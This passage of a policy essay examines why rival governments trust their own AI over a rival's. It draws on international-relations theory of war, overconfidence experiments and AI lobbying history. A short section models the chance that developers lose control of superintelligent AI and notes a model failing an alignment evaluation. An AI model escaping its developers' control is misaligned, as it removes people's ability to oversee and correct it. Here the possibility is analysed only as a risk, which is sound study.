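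Amodei gives the example that the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. The government can also buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk. Amodei wants Congress to close that loophole, and he suggests that courts or a legal review panel have an off switch for autonomous weapons. These proposals would be unnecessary if existing institutions were enough. They also support his side of the argument, because they show that the head of an American company can publicly demand limits on his own government's use of AI.

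American institutions protect Americans better than they protect foreigners. A Chinese citizen can't vote in an American election, and the constitutional limit on searches generally doesn't cover foreigners abroad. So a Chinese official could fear American AI even if he believed American courts work as intended. American institutions give an American a good reason to prefer American AI, and a citizen of an allied democracy a somewhat weaker one. The comparison is less clear for people in China, because they face American power with few of those protections but, as Amodei says, would be the most likely victims of their own government's AI.

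### Loss of control

A court's power to order a general to stand down doesn't let it change an AI's goals. Amodei wrote in November that whether developers lose control of an AI depends on "how carefully it is trained", how well they can see what is happening inside the model, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Only the last has much to do with a country's institutions.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the chance that a country's developers lose control of superintelligent AI, and count that outcome as total catastrophe, with a harm of 1. Let *m* be the expected harm from misuse if they keep control. The expected harm from that country's AI is *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*. If both countries have the same *c*, the own-rival gap is

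(1 − *c*)(*m*ᵣ − *m*ₒ),

where *m*ᵣ is the rival's figure and *m*ₒ is one's own. Suppose that misuse would cost 0.05 if one's own country won and 0.40 if the rival did.

| Chance of losing control (*c*) | Harm if own country is first | Harm if rival is first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | 0.1925 | 0.49 | 0.2975 |
| 0.30 | 0.335 | 0.58 | 0.245 |
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.70 | 0.175 |

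The difference between the two governments is the same in every row, but it matters only if somebody is still in charge, so it matters less as the chance of losing control (*c*) rises. In the opening section's example, racing was worthwhile only if the gap was above 0.25. Here the gap falls below that once *c* passes about 0.29. On these numbers, racing would still be only just worthwhile at Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

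Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks Amodei why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. A more powerful AI gives more reason to fear a government that misuses it, but it is probably also harder to control. An official who cites superintelligence as a reason to fear misuse therefore can't ignore the risk of losing control of it.

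Defenders of the institutional argument can reasonably reply that open institutions also find engineering faults sooner. Engineers can speak to reporters, outside researchers can test products, and companies that hide a defect may end up in court. If this lowers *c* for one's own country, much of the gap in expected harm returns. With a 30% chance of losing control at home and 40% in the rival country, the expected harms are 0.335 and 0.64, a gap of 0.305.

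The OpenAI incident partly supports this reply. METR, an independent evaluation group, published an investigation of it in August 2026, and within weeks the head of a competing company was using it to argue for a slowdown. OpenAI also halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it failed an internal alignment evaluation. By contrast, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, though this doesn't show whether Chinese models are measurably less safe.

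However, the incident also happened at a leading American company, and the public learned about it afterwards. Openness is most useful when a society can survive its first mistakes and learn from them, which may not be possible with superintelligence. Press freedom is also not much help if reporters can't find out what is happening in the laboratory, and much of what outsiders know about advanced AI comes from the companies that build it. Amodei wants evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees so that somebody outside the company can verify its safety practices.

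An autocracy might even have an advantage, because a party that tolerates no other centre of power has a strong motive to stop an AI from becoming one and can order every company in the country to halt. But it has to know when to give the order, and China's famine shows how badly informed a government can be when its officials are afraid to report failure.

These considerations favour open societies somewhat, though much less clearly than they do on misuse. Even so, the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* concludes that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governing them has to include states outside a democratic coalition. Amodei's proposal to seek coordination with China suggests that he partly agrees.

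### Why people fear democracies less

Ordinary people also treat a country's form of government as evidence of how dangerous it is. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks showed this in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), using survey experiments in Britain and the United States. Participants read about a country that would soon build its first nuclear bomb. The researchers varied whether it was a democracy, along with its alliances, trade and military strength. They asked whether the participants' own country should attack the other country's nuclear sites.

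In Britain, 34% of participants supported an attack when the country was not a democracy, compared with 21% when it was. The difference in the United States was about 11 percentage points. Participants thought a democracy was less likely to threaten or attack other countries with its new weapons, and they had stronger moral objections to bombing one. The country's form of government made little difference to how costly or successful they expected an attack to be.

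The participants' lower fear of democracies could be a sound inference. Democracies have very rarely fought one another, so a British or American participant who knew nothing else about a country's intentions had reason to fear it less if it was a democracy. But it could also be in-group favouritism, which would produce the same answers because the participants lived in democracies and a country described as one was like their own.

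Running the experiment in an autocracy helps to separate these explanations. If people simply favour countries like their own, citizens of an autocracy should be more willing to attack a democracy than another autocracy. Mark Bell and Kai Quek ran the experiment in China and found, in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2018), that participants there were also less willing to use force against a democracy.

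This counts against the simplest version of the bias explanation. It doesn't prove that the inference was sound, because people in many countries may admire democracy without knowing anything about its record in war. The experiments also didn't name the countries, so participants had little information about a democracy besides that label. An official judging China or the United States has decades of conduct to consider, and should give the label less weight.

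## The view that uncertainty and interest explain the belief

Officials can study decades of a rival's conduct and still not know what its laboratories are doing this year. Two governments that were equally careful with AI could therefore fear each other's programmes without having a flattering view of themselves. Officials and companies may also describe the danger as greater than they think it is because they gain from it. If uncertainty and interest are enough to explain the belief, it need not come from a positive illusion.

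### How rational rivals can disagree

The argument about uncertainty comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) worked out which settlements two rational governments would both prefer to fighting. Suppose two people can either agree on how to divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

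The same reasoning applies to two states, A and B, with a disputed prize worth 1. Let *p* be A's chance of winning a war, and let the war cost A *c₁* and B *c₂*. A expects to get *p* − *c₁* by fighting, so it won't accept less. B expects 1 − *p* − *c₂*, so the most it will concede to A is *p* + *c₂*. Both sides prefer any division between those two figures to a war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width is *c₁* + *c₂*.

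The range can disappear if the two sides estimate A's chance differently. If A puts it at *p₁* and B puts it at *p₂*, A demands at least *p₁* − *c₁* and B concedes at most *p₂* + *c₂*. A deal is possible only if

*p₁* − *p₂* ≤ *c₁* + *c₂*.

Suppose A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, B thinks A's chance is only 0.4, and war would do each side 0.1 in damage. A won't take less than 0.6, and B won't give more than 0.5. Their estimates differ by 0.3 and the damage adds up to only 0.2, so no deal is acceptable to both. If A lowered its estimate to 0.55, it would accept anything above 0.45, and a deal would be possible.

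Fearon considered three reasons why the two sides' estimates might differ. Leaders may believe patriotic talk about the courage of their own soldiers, which is a form of illusion. Analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because modern war is too complicated for them. Or each side may have private information, such as its war plans or how long its population would go on fighting. Only private information can explain a disagreement between fully rational leaders, because rational people who know the same things should reach the same conclusion.

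Leaders could still avoid the war by sharing what they know, but they have reasons to bluff and to hide information. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by revealing it.

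The case doesn't rule out illusion. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish, who found that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt. Nish thought Japanese secrecy might have caused this, so it is hard to separate illusion from uncertainty even a century later.

### Whether a rival's confidence should be a warning

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, objected that rational leaders would not stay optimistic once they saw that the other side was also willing to fight. They illustrated this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or loses anything.

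If Alice rolls a 4, she would beat three of Bob's possible numbers and lose to only two, so it seems worth playing. But Bob can reason the same way and will play only if he has at least a 4, in which case Alice can do no better than tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or higher, but Bob will work this out too, and then a 5 can't win either. Eventually only a player with a 6 would agree to play, and every game would be a tie, so rational players would never pay the fee.

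A rival's willingness to fight is evidence that a leader's own chances are worse than they seemed, and leaders who took this into account would settle. Fey and Ramsay extended this result to leaders who reason imperfectly in certain ways, such as taking information at face value. If they are right, mutual optimism can cause war only if leaders reason even worse than this, which would favour the illusion explanation.

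Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), replied that a state can't decline a war the way a person can decline a bet, because a dissatisfied rival can attack anyway. In Fey and Ramsay's model, either side can impose a settlement on the other. Slantchev and Tarar gave the example of a state that expects 1/4 from a war but has to accept a settlement worth 1/5.

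They also showed how rational states could end up fighting. In an invented example based on their model, a state makes one final offer to a rival that is equally likely to be strong (with a 0.75 chance of winning a war) or weak (with a 0.25 chance). War would again reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong rival will accept nothing below 0.65, but a weak one will accept 0.15.

| Offer to the rival | If the rival is weak, the state gets | If the rival is strong, the state gets | Average |
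|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 (after a war) | 0.50 |

The low offer is better on average, so a rational state makes it and accepts an even chance of war. War happens only if the state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the rival is in fact strong. Both sides are therefore optimistic when war starts, even though neither has reasoned badly.

The strong rival wants to prove its strength and get the better offer, but it can't do so just by acting tough, because a weak rival would act tough too. In the dice game, by contrast, agreeing to play is a reliable sign of a good roll, because nobody gains by agreeing with a bad one.

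Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, analysed crises in which either side can start a war alone, and found that mutual optimism was never necessary for war. One optimistic side is enough to create some risk of war, and war can start even when both sides are pessimistic. A state's decision to attack makes a difference only if its rival would otherwise hold back. If only a vulnerable rival would hold back, attacking may be worthwhile even for a pessimistic state.

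Rational states can therefore fight without any illusion, and a race between two countries does not prove that both are overconfident. But Fey and Ramsay's original point still partly applies to AI. If American officials learned that Chinese engineers were sincerely confident in China's safeguards, they should count this as some evidence that the safeguards were good. However, officials mostly hear public reassurance, which a careless government would also offer.

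### Fear of what nobody can verify

John Herz described the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the idea in the 1970s. The dilemma arises because no world government protects states from one another, and no state can observe what its neighbours intend. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, applies Herz's idea to AI. No binding treaty governs the technology, and the United States and China are suspicious of each other. The measures each takes to protect itself leave neither country safer.

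In an article on a Tsinghua University website, Xiao gives examples from both countries. China's industrial plans and its Belt and Road infrastructure programme made Washington fear for its global leadership. The United States then restricted exports of important technologies in the name of national security, and Beijing saw this as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance.

An invented example shows how uncertainty could produce the belief that one's own AI is safer. Suppose half of all AI programmes are careful, with an expected harm of 0.1, and half are careless, with an expected harm of 0.5. Each government knows which kind it has but can't tell which kind its rival has, so it should expect a harm of 0.3 from the rival's programme. A government with a careful programme should therefore expect its rival's programme to do 0.2 more harm than its own (0.3 − 0.1). If both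 programmes are careful, both governments will expect this difference and be wrong, even though neither is biased, because the two programmes are equally safe.

However, a government that knows its own programme is careless should have a gap of −0.2 and think its rival's AI is safer. The average gap across all governments is zero. Uncertainty can therefore explain why some governments trust their own AI more, but not why all of them would. It also doesn't explain well what ordinary citizens believe, since few have private information about either country's laboratories.

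A government may well be sensible to prepare for a careless rival, because the harm would be so great. This is a reason to take precautions, but the expected harm is still 0.3. One could reply that a prudent government assumes the worst about a rival, but an official who starts to treat the worst case as the likely one has made a mistake, even if it began as prudence.

Fearon argued that the security dilemma doesn't by itself explain why states fight, because it leaves open why they can't reassure each other. For AI, the difficulty of inspection explains this fairly well. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

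In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) adds that the difficulty of ruling out military use depends on the country as well as the technology. It is greater where the state can direct private companies and where civilian and military industries work closely together. China has deliberately brought these industries closer under Xi Jinping. Kot cites a study of the Chinese military's AI contracts in 2020, in which private technology companies made up about 61% of the 273 known suppliers.

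American export policy changed as civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart. In 2007 the United States still generally approved sales to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly help its armed forces. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on the American trade blacklist for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022 the United States stopped trying to separate acceptable customers from unacceptable ones for the most advanced chips, and restricted sales to all of China.

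This pattern fits the uncertainty explanation, but relations between the two countries were also getting worse for other reasons. Earlier history suggests that uncertainty about how a country will use a technology frightens people mainly when they already distrust that country. In the 1980s, the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar because it wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Today Taiwan dominates advanced chip production, which worries Washington much less than China's progress does.

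Kot also thinks that cognitive biases made Americans too confident in the 1990s that trade would liberalise China. This counts against the illusion explanation, at least if that explanation predicts that people always judge a rival too harshly. Kot studied only American perceptions, but a Chinese analyst could have similar doubts about American AI companies with large Pentagon contracts.

Even with perfect information, a government might still fear its rival. Suppose winning a war is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and fighting takes 0.1 from each side. The rival has a 0.5 chance of winning today but will have a 0.9 chance once its new AI is ready. The government can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting today but only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting later, so the rival could then demand everything. The rival might promise to be moderate, but nobody could make it keep the promise. Fearon calls this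 a commitment problem. The government fears the peace it would have to accept later, although it has misjudged nothing and need not think its rival especially wicked.

This view explains why both sides might expect a rival's victory to do more harm to their own nation, but not why either would expect it to do more harm to humanity. It also assumes that AI will change the balance of power dramatically. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. But Karl Mueller argues in another chapter that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so the fear of such a strike could be dangerous even if the strike were impossible.

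### What people gain from the threat

AI companies have also benefited from talk of a dangerous rival. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

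The following year, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

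In 2024, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

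Government officials have their own reasons to talk this way. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Governments also want to look like the defender. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany was backing Austria because he feared Germany would look like the aggressor and lose support at home and in Britain. American and Chinese officials have a similar reason to call their own AI programmes defensive, whatever they actually believe.

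The lobbying history shows a motive to exaggerate, but people with such a motive can still be sincere. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are true believers. Kot found only anecdotal evidence that companies' pursuit of profit is driving the competition, and knew of no systematic test of that claim.

The differences between companies are more informative than any one company's warnings. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Each position suits the company that holds it. But one can find a self-interested reason for almost any position, so the interest explanation is hard to refute. Transformer itself discloses that its main funder also supported some of the organisations that influenced the Biden administration's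 policy on chips.

Interest also explains what companies and officials say better than it explains what the public believes. Most Americans who fear Chinese AI don't stand to win a contract. They may have picked up the fear from people who do, but they hold it sincerely, and it could be mistaken without anyone lying.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Private documents would help show how leaders interpreted warnings. Historians know how German leaders interpreted Russian warnings in 1914 because their papers survive. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect on leaders who already expected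 a bluff.

If comparable papers about AI showed that officials were as sure of their own country's safety in private as in public, that would point towards illusion. If officials were much less alarmed about the rival in private, interest would be the better explanation. Uncertain officials would give wide ranges and ask for better intelligence. Private statements can also be salesmanship, as with Altman's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials, so the most useful papers would be those not written to persuade anyone, such as a laboratory's internal estimates of risk.

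People's reactions to new information would be even more revealing. In the earlier example, the government with a careful programme expected a harm of 0.3 from its rival and had a gap of 0.2. If an inspection passes 90% of careful programmes and 30% of careless ones, and the rival passes, the chance that the rival is careful rises from 50% to 75%. The expected harm then falls to 0.2, and the gap halves to 0.1. An official who was only uncertain would become less worried by about that amount, but one who explained the result away, as Kahneman and Renshon's work would predict, would hardly change his mind.

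Officials might have good reason to distrust the inspection, so the test works best if both sides agree in advance on what counts as passing. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. If uncertainty is the main cause of the fear, such a scheme should reduce that fear. If the fear persisted despite reliable evidence of peaceful use, uncertainty would be a much weaker explanation, although a government might still worry about what its rival would do later.

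Bets could separate sincere beliefs from sales talk. Officials and executives could bet on whether independent evaluators will find more serious failures in Chinese or American models next year, since a bet about the end of the world could never be collected. Anyone who publicly calls Chinese AI far more dangerous but refuses even odds on such a bet is probably exaggerating. A person with an illusion would accept gladly and lose money over many such bets.

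The bets people have already made are less useful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned that the free world's survival was at stake, started a hedge fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He evidently believes the AI boom will continue, but his investments could make money whether or not Chinese AI is dangerous.

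## Do states overrate their chances before wars?

A government's decision to start a war can usually be checked against the result within a few years. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites estimates that states have lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started since 1500, and most of those they started since 1945. Reiter and Stam, who left out draws, found a better record for the states that attacked. Even a poor record wouldn't prove bad judgment, though. A government might sensibly start a war that it has a 40% chance of winning if it expects peace to go even worse. Showing overconfidence would require comparing how often governments win with how often they expected to, and leaders rarely write down their chances as a number.

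### A wargame over diamonds

Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues measured overconfidence in an experiment, published as *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). They recruited 200 people and obtained complete data from 186. Each player led an imaginary country in a dispute over diamonds and played six rounds against a randomly assigned opponent. Before the game, each player predicted their rank among the 200.

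In a group without bias, these predictions would average about 100. They averaged 72.3, so the players as a group overrated their rank. Men did most of the overrating. Their predictions averaged 56.5, while women's averaged 93.9, which is close to accurate.

A player who finishes 72nd out of 200 has done better than about 64% of the others. If the better player always won, two typical players facing each other would each expect a 64% chance of winning, which is mutual optimism. Two typical men would each expect about 72%.

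The players also knew little about their own ability. If they had known it well, their predicted and actual ranks would have had a strong positive correlation. The correlation was −0.16, so those who expected to do best tended to do slightly worse than the rest. But the predictions account for less than 3% of the variation in results, so this is weak evidence that confidence hurt them.

The result most relevant to war also has the weakest statistical support. Players who attacked without provocation had given themselves higher rankings than other players gave themselves, but the p-value was 0.049, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If confidence were unrelated to attacking, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in twenty. The difference was not statistically significant among the men alone or among the women alone.

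This matters because the men were both more confident and more aggressive. Suppose men predict on average that they will rank 56th and women that they will rank 94th, whether or not they attack, and that 40% of men attack but only 20% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, two-thirds of the attackers will be men. The attackers' average prediction will be about 69 and everyone else's about 78, even though confidence affected nobody's behaviour. Real effects are also harder to detect in smaller groups, so the game doesn't rule out a link between confidence and attacking, but it can't separate confidence from everything else that differs between men and women. The same problem arose with testosterone, which was related to players' expectations overall but not within either sex. When Johnson and colleagues later cited the game as support for a causal link between overconfidence and war,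 they didn't mention this problem.

Most of the players were young and college-educated. They had no advisers, intelligence reports or history with their opponents, and nobody died if they were wrong. The game is good evidence that people like these overrate their rank in a contest they haven't tried yet, which is consistent with much other psychological research. It is much weaker evidence about a cabinet that has spent months studying one particular enemy. The men's result is also limited evidence about leaders who have started wars, because although most of those leaders were men, they differed from the players in many other ways.

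### What leaders expected

The historian Geoffrey Blainey treated optimism as a central cause of war in *The Causes of War* (1973). He argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, and end when the fighting has brought them to agree. Leaders may go to war without expecting a triumph if they think the war will be short and the losses small, as many did in 1914.

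The doctoral thesis *Who dares wins* (Johnson, 2004) compared two crises that ended in war (1914 and Vietnam) with two that did not (Munich and the Cuban missile crisis). Johnson concluded that illusions had more influence in the two that led to war. This is a better design than collecting examples of arrogance before wars. If leaders had been just as overconfident at Munich as in 1914, overconfidence could hardly explain why only one of those crises led to war.

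The cases only partly support this conclusion. In 1914 German leaders were often frightened as well as boastful. Johnson and Tierney (2019), in *Bad World*, quote the historian Christopher Clark, who wondered how so much foreboding could go with so much swagger, "often in the very same individuals." Vietnam fits even less well, because Lyndon Johnson had doubts when he escalated the war. Johnson and Tierney themselves describe the later escalation as a gamble to avoid a loss. People often take bad bets to avoid accepting defeat, and they can do so without expecting to win.

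At Munich, the British overestimated the damage that German bombers would do by a factor of twenty-five, according to Johnson and Tierney. This pessimistic illusion helped to keep the peace, at least for a year. Of the four cases, the Cuban missile crisis probably supports the theory best. John F. Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strike that several advisers wanted, and both governments were clearly afraid of a nuclear war.

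Sometimes both sides are overconfident. Johnson and Tierney cite a 2001 book by Sumit Ganguly, who found that India and Pakistan each overrated its prospects in a war against the other. Authoritarian rule made Pakistan's overconfidence worse, while open debate restrained India's somewhat, which supports the institutional argument.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a more recent example. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues found, in a report for Britain's Royal United Services Institute, that Russia planned to invade over ten days and be ready to annex the country by August. The plan makes little sense unless Russia badly overrated its own army or underrated Ukraine's. However, American officials also thought Kyiv could fall within days, and they had no patriotic reason to admire the Russian army. So at least part of Russia's mistake was one a foreign observer could make from the same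 evidence.

Before the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, US officials told Donald Trump that Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz and attack American forces, and that its regime could survive, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, warned that killing Iran's leader could bring a hard-line successor to power.

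Turse (2026) wrote in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that by June Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. After six months of war and failed diplomacy, he was relying on sanctions and a blockade. He had promised the public a swift victory, but in September advisers were privately warning that the conflict could last until the end of his term, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Raw Story's *'Everyone pays'* (2026).

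If these accounts are right, parts of the American government anticipated the main dangers and the president went ahead anyway. This supports the idea that a state can act on an overconfident judgment even when its analysts don't share it. But Trump may have promised a swift victory in public without privately expecting one, and he may have thought the war worth fighting even if it went on for years. The warnings were also about what could happen, rather than what probably would. And journalists had more reason to look for ignored warnings because the war went badly, though governments are warned against wars that succeed too.

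### Pessimists leave less trace

Historians study the wars that happened. Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of misperception, wrote of an "almost inescapable tendency to look at cases of conflict, surprise, and error." A leader who judged the odds poor and decided against war may have left little record beyond a few memos.

Studying only wars can make governments look overconfident even if they are accurate on average. Suppose 90 governments each face a rival that they would beat half the time. Thirty put their chances at 30%, 30 at 50% and 30 at 70%, and only those that put their chances above 60% attack. A historian will later find 30 wars, started by leaders who all expected a 70% chance of victory but won half the time. If the historian could include the 60 governments that stayed at peace, the average estimate would be 50%, which is correct.

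Daniel Altman, a political scientist, called this the strategist's curse, by analogy with a bidder who wins an auction because he overestimated the item's value. The attackers' optimism in the example is still false and causes the wars. But it comes from ordinary error and the rule about who attacks, so it isn't evidence that people in general overrate their own country. The illusion view depends on that stronger claim because it is supposed to explain why officials on both sides trust their own AI, including officials who have never started a war.

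Johnson's two peaceful cases, Munich and the Cuban missile crisis, reduce the selection problem without removing it. Both are famous because they came so close to war, and his sample omits the far more numerous disputes in which nobody seriously considered fighting. Johnson also knew how each crisis ended when he assessed the leaders' confidence, and the same memo can look arrogant if a disaster followed it but resolute if the other side backed down.

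### Confidence after the decision

Most of the well-known statements of optimism date from the last weeks before a war. Johnson and Dominic Tierney's *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011) offers an explanation based on a psychological model of decision-making, named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed to begin a civil war. According to the model, people weigh the costs and benefits of their options fairly impartially before they decide. Afterwards they concentrate on carrying out the decision, become less open to contrary information, exaggerate their control and expect to succeed.

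In 1968 Robert Knox and James Inkster reported that people at a Canadian racetrack who had just placed a bet were more confident in their horse than people who were about to place one. Placing the bet had given them no new information about the horse.

Johnson and Tierney applied this to leaders. Leaders can pass the same point without choosing war if they come to believe the other side is forcing it on them. That would explain why governments that have been anxious for years can become cheerful when the danger is greatest, as several did in 1914.

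On this theory, the decision to fight causes some of the optimism that historians find. That optimism can still do harm, because leaders may adopt overambitious plans or reject a late settlement. If each side's estimate of its own chances rises by 15 percentage points, and each side's expected losses from war equal 10% of the value of what is in dispute, Fearon's bargaining range disappears, even if both estimates were accurate a week earlier.

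It is hard to tell when a leader began to feel committed to war, and a historian who already believes the theory may date the commitment from the first signs of optimism. Leaders who have decided on war also need to reassure their soldiers and voters, so they will sound more confident whether or not they feel more confident.

Officials in a technology race might show the same shift, becoming more confident in their own safeguards after committing to the race, even if the safeguards hadn't changed. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by asking the same officials how confident they are before and after they commit.

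### Why overconfidence might win

Overconfident states that keep starting wars they lose would presumably either learn or disappear. Johnson and colleagues tested this with a computer model in which, by default, 50 simulated states fight over a grid of 900 provinces.

Each state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor, α, to judge its strength. A state with an α of 1 is accurate, while one with an α of 1.5 thinks it is 50% stronger than it is. Overconfidence here means overrating one's own performance. States see their rivals' true strength, and true strength affects who wins. The median α is 1 at the start, so about half the states overrate themselves and half underrate themselves.

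In each round, states collect resources from their provinces. Each then attacks the neighbour it has the best chance of beating, if it puts that chance above 50%. The winner takes one province from the loser. A state with 80 units of resources and an α of 1.5 thinks it has 120, so it will attack a neighbour with 100 units and will probably lose. The researchers therefore initially hypothesized that overconfident states would die out.

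Most simulations ended with a single state, usually an overconfident one, in control of the whole grid. When the researchers changed the size of the grid, the number of states and several other settings, the median α at the end was always above 1, ranging from about 1.05 to 3.1. But states with an extremely high α did poorly, so moderate overconfidence worked best.

Johnson and colleagues found three reasons for this. First, overconfident states fight more wars. Many perish, but a few win several wars in a row, and the provinces they gain make the next war easier. Second, they tend to attack a weak neighbour at the same time as other states do, so the victim has to divide its forces. Third, overconfidence offsets caution. If states attack only when they put their chances above, say, 70%, an accurate state will pass up a war it has a 60% chance of winning, and an overconfident one will take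 it.

These results depend on the model's rules. In the basic model, states lose nothing in a war except the province that the loser gives up. As the researchers increased the losses from fighting, the advantage of overconfidence shrank. It also reversed if states were willing to attack with less than a 50% chance of winning, because states that judged their chances accurately were then already taking too many risks. Even when overconfidence spreads in the model, it can ruin many of the states that have it. The simulated states can't form defensive alliances, which in the real world have often stopped conquerors. Johnson and colleagues don't claim that overconfidence still benefits states, and they suspect that it now mostly keeps them from adjusting to the heavier losses of modern war.

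Johnson and James Fowler, another political scientist, published a simpler model in the journal Nature the same year. In it, two contestants can each claim the same prize. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one wins. Neither can judge the other's strength exactly. Overconfidence spreads through the model's population as long as the prize is large enough compared with the harm from fighting.

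A simplified version shows how large the prize has to be. Let *r* be the prize, *c* the cost of a fight to each side, *p* a contestant's chance of being the stronger, and *q* the chance that the rival also claims. Claiming the prize is worth (1 − *q*)*r* + *q*(*pr* − *c*) on average, and staying out is worth nothing. Claiming therefore pays if

*r*/*c* > *q* / (1 − *q* + *qp*).

Take a contestant who is probably the weaker, with a *p* of 0.4:

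| Chance that the rival also claims (*q*) | Smallest prize worth claiming |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times the cost of a fight |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times the cost |
| 0.2 | 0.23 times the cost |

A contestant who claims only when he thinks he is the stronger will always stay out if he judges his 0.4 accurately. If he is overconfident and mistakes it for 0.6, he will claim, and he will gain on average if the prize is larger than the figure in the table.

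But an accurate contestant could do this calculation himself and claim the prize only when he expected to gain by it, so overconfidence would have no advantage over him. The same applies to the cautious states in the larger model. Both models compare overconfidence with the crude rule of fighting only if the odds are good enough, whatever the prize. They plausibly explain how a bias could have spread among people or states that relied on such rules, but they don't show why a government with analysts and time to think should prefer a wrong estimate to a right one.

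### Confident and afraid at once

In the larger model, states overrate only themselves. Johnson and colleagues defended this by saying that people are not biased when they judge third parties. Eight years later, in *Bad World*, Johnson and Tierney argued that people judge others with a strong negativity bias, meaning that bad information influences people more than equally good information does.

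Psychologists have found a negativity bias in hundreds of studies. People find an angry face in a crowd of happy ones faster than a happy face in a crowd of angry ones. When researchers asked how many lives a murderer would have to save, risking his own each time, to be forgiven, the median answer was 25. In some studies, bad information had four or five times the influence of good information.

States seem to behave similarly. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, took Soviet concessions as a sign of weakness and a reason for more pressure. In 2009, 18 years after the Soviet Union collapsed, 69% of the members of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the world was at least as dangerous for the United States as it had been during the Cold War.

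A later survey experiment, *Quick on the Draw*, supports part of this argument. It asked a representative sample of Americans to judge another state's military moves. They took mobilising a small part of its army as a credible sign of hostility, but didn't see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. Respondents like these would be hard to reassure, although they were members of the public with no other intelligence to rely on.

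Johnson and Tierney reconcile fear with overconfidence by arguing that people are too positive about their own abilities and prospects, and too negative about other people and the world around them. Memory follows the same pattern. Of the 105 comparisons they counted in a well-known book on how American leaders used history, 87 were with past failures. Thinking so much about failure may not make leaders more modest, because people also tend to play down their own part in what went wrong.

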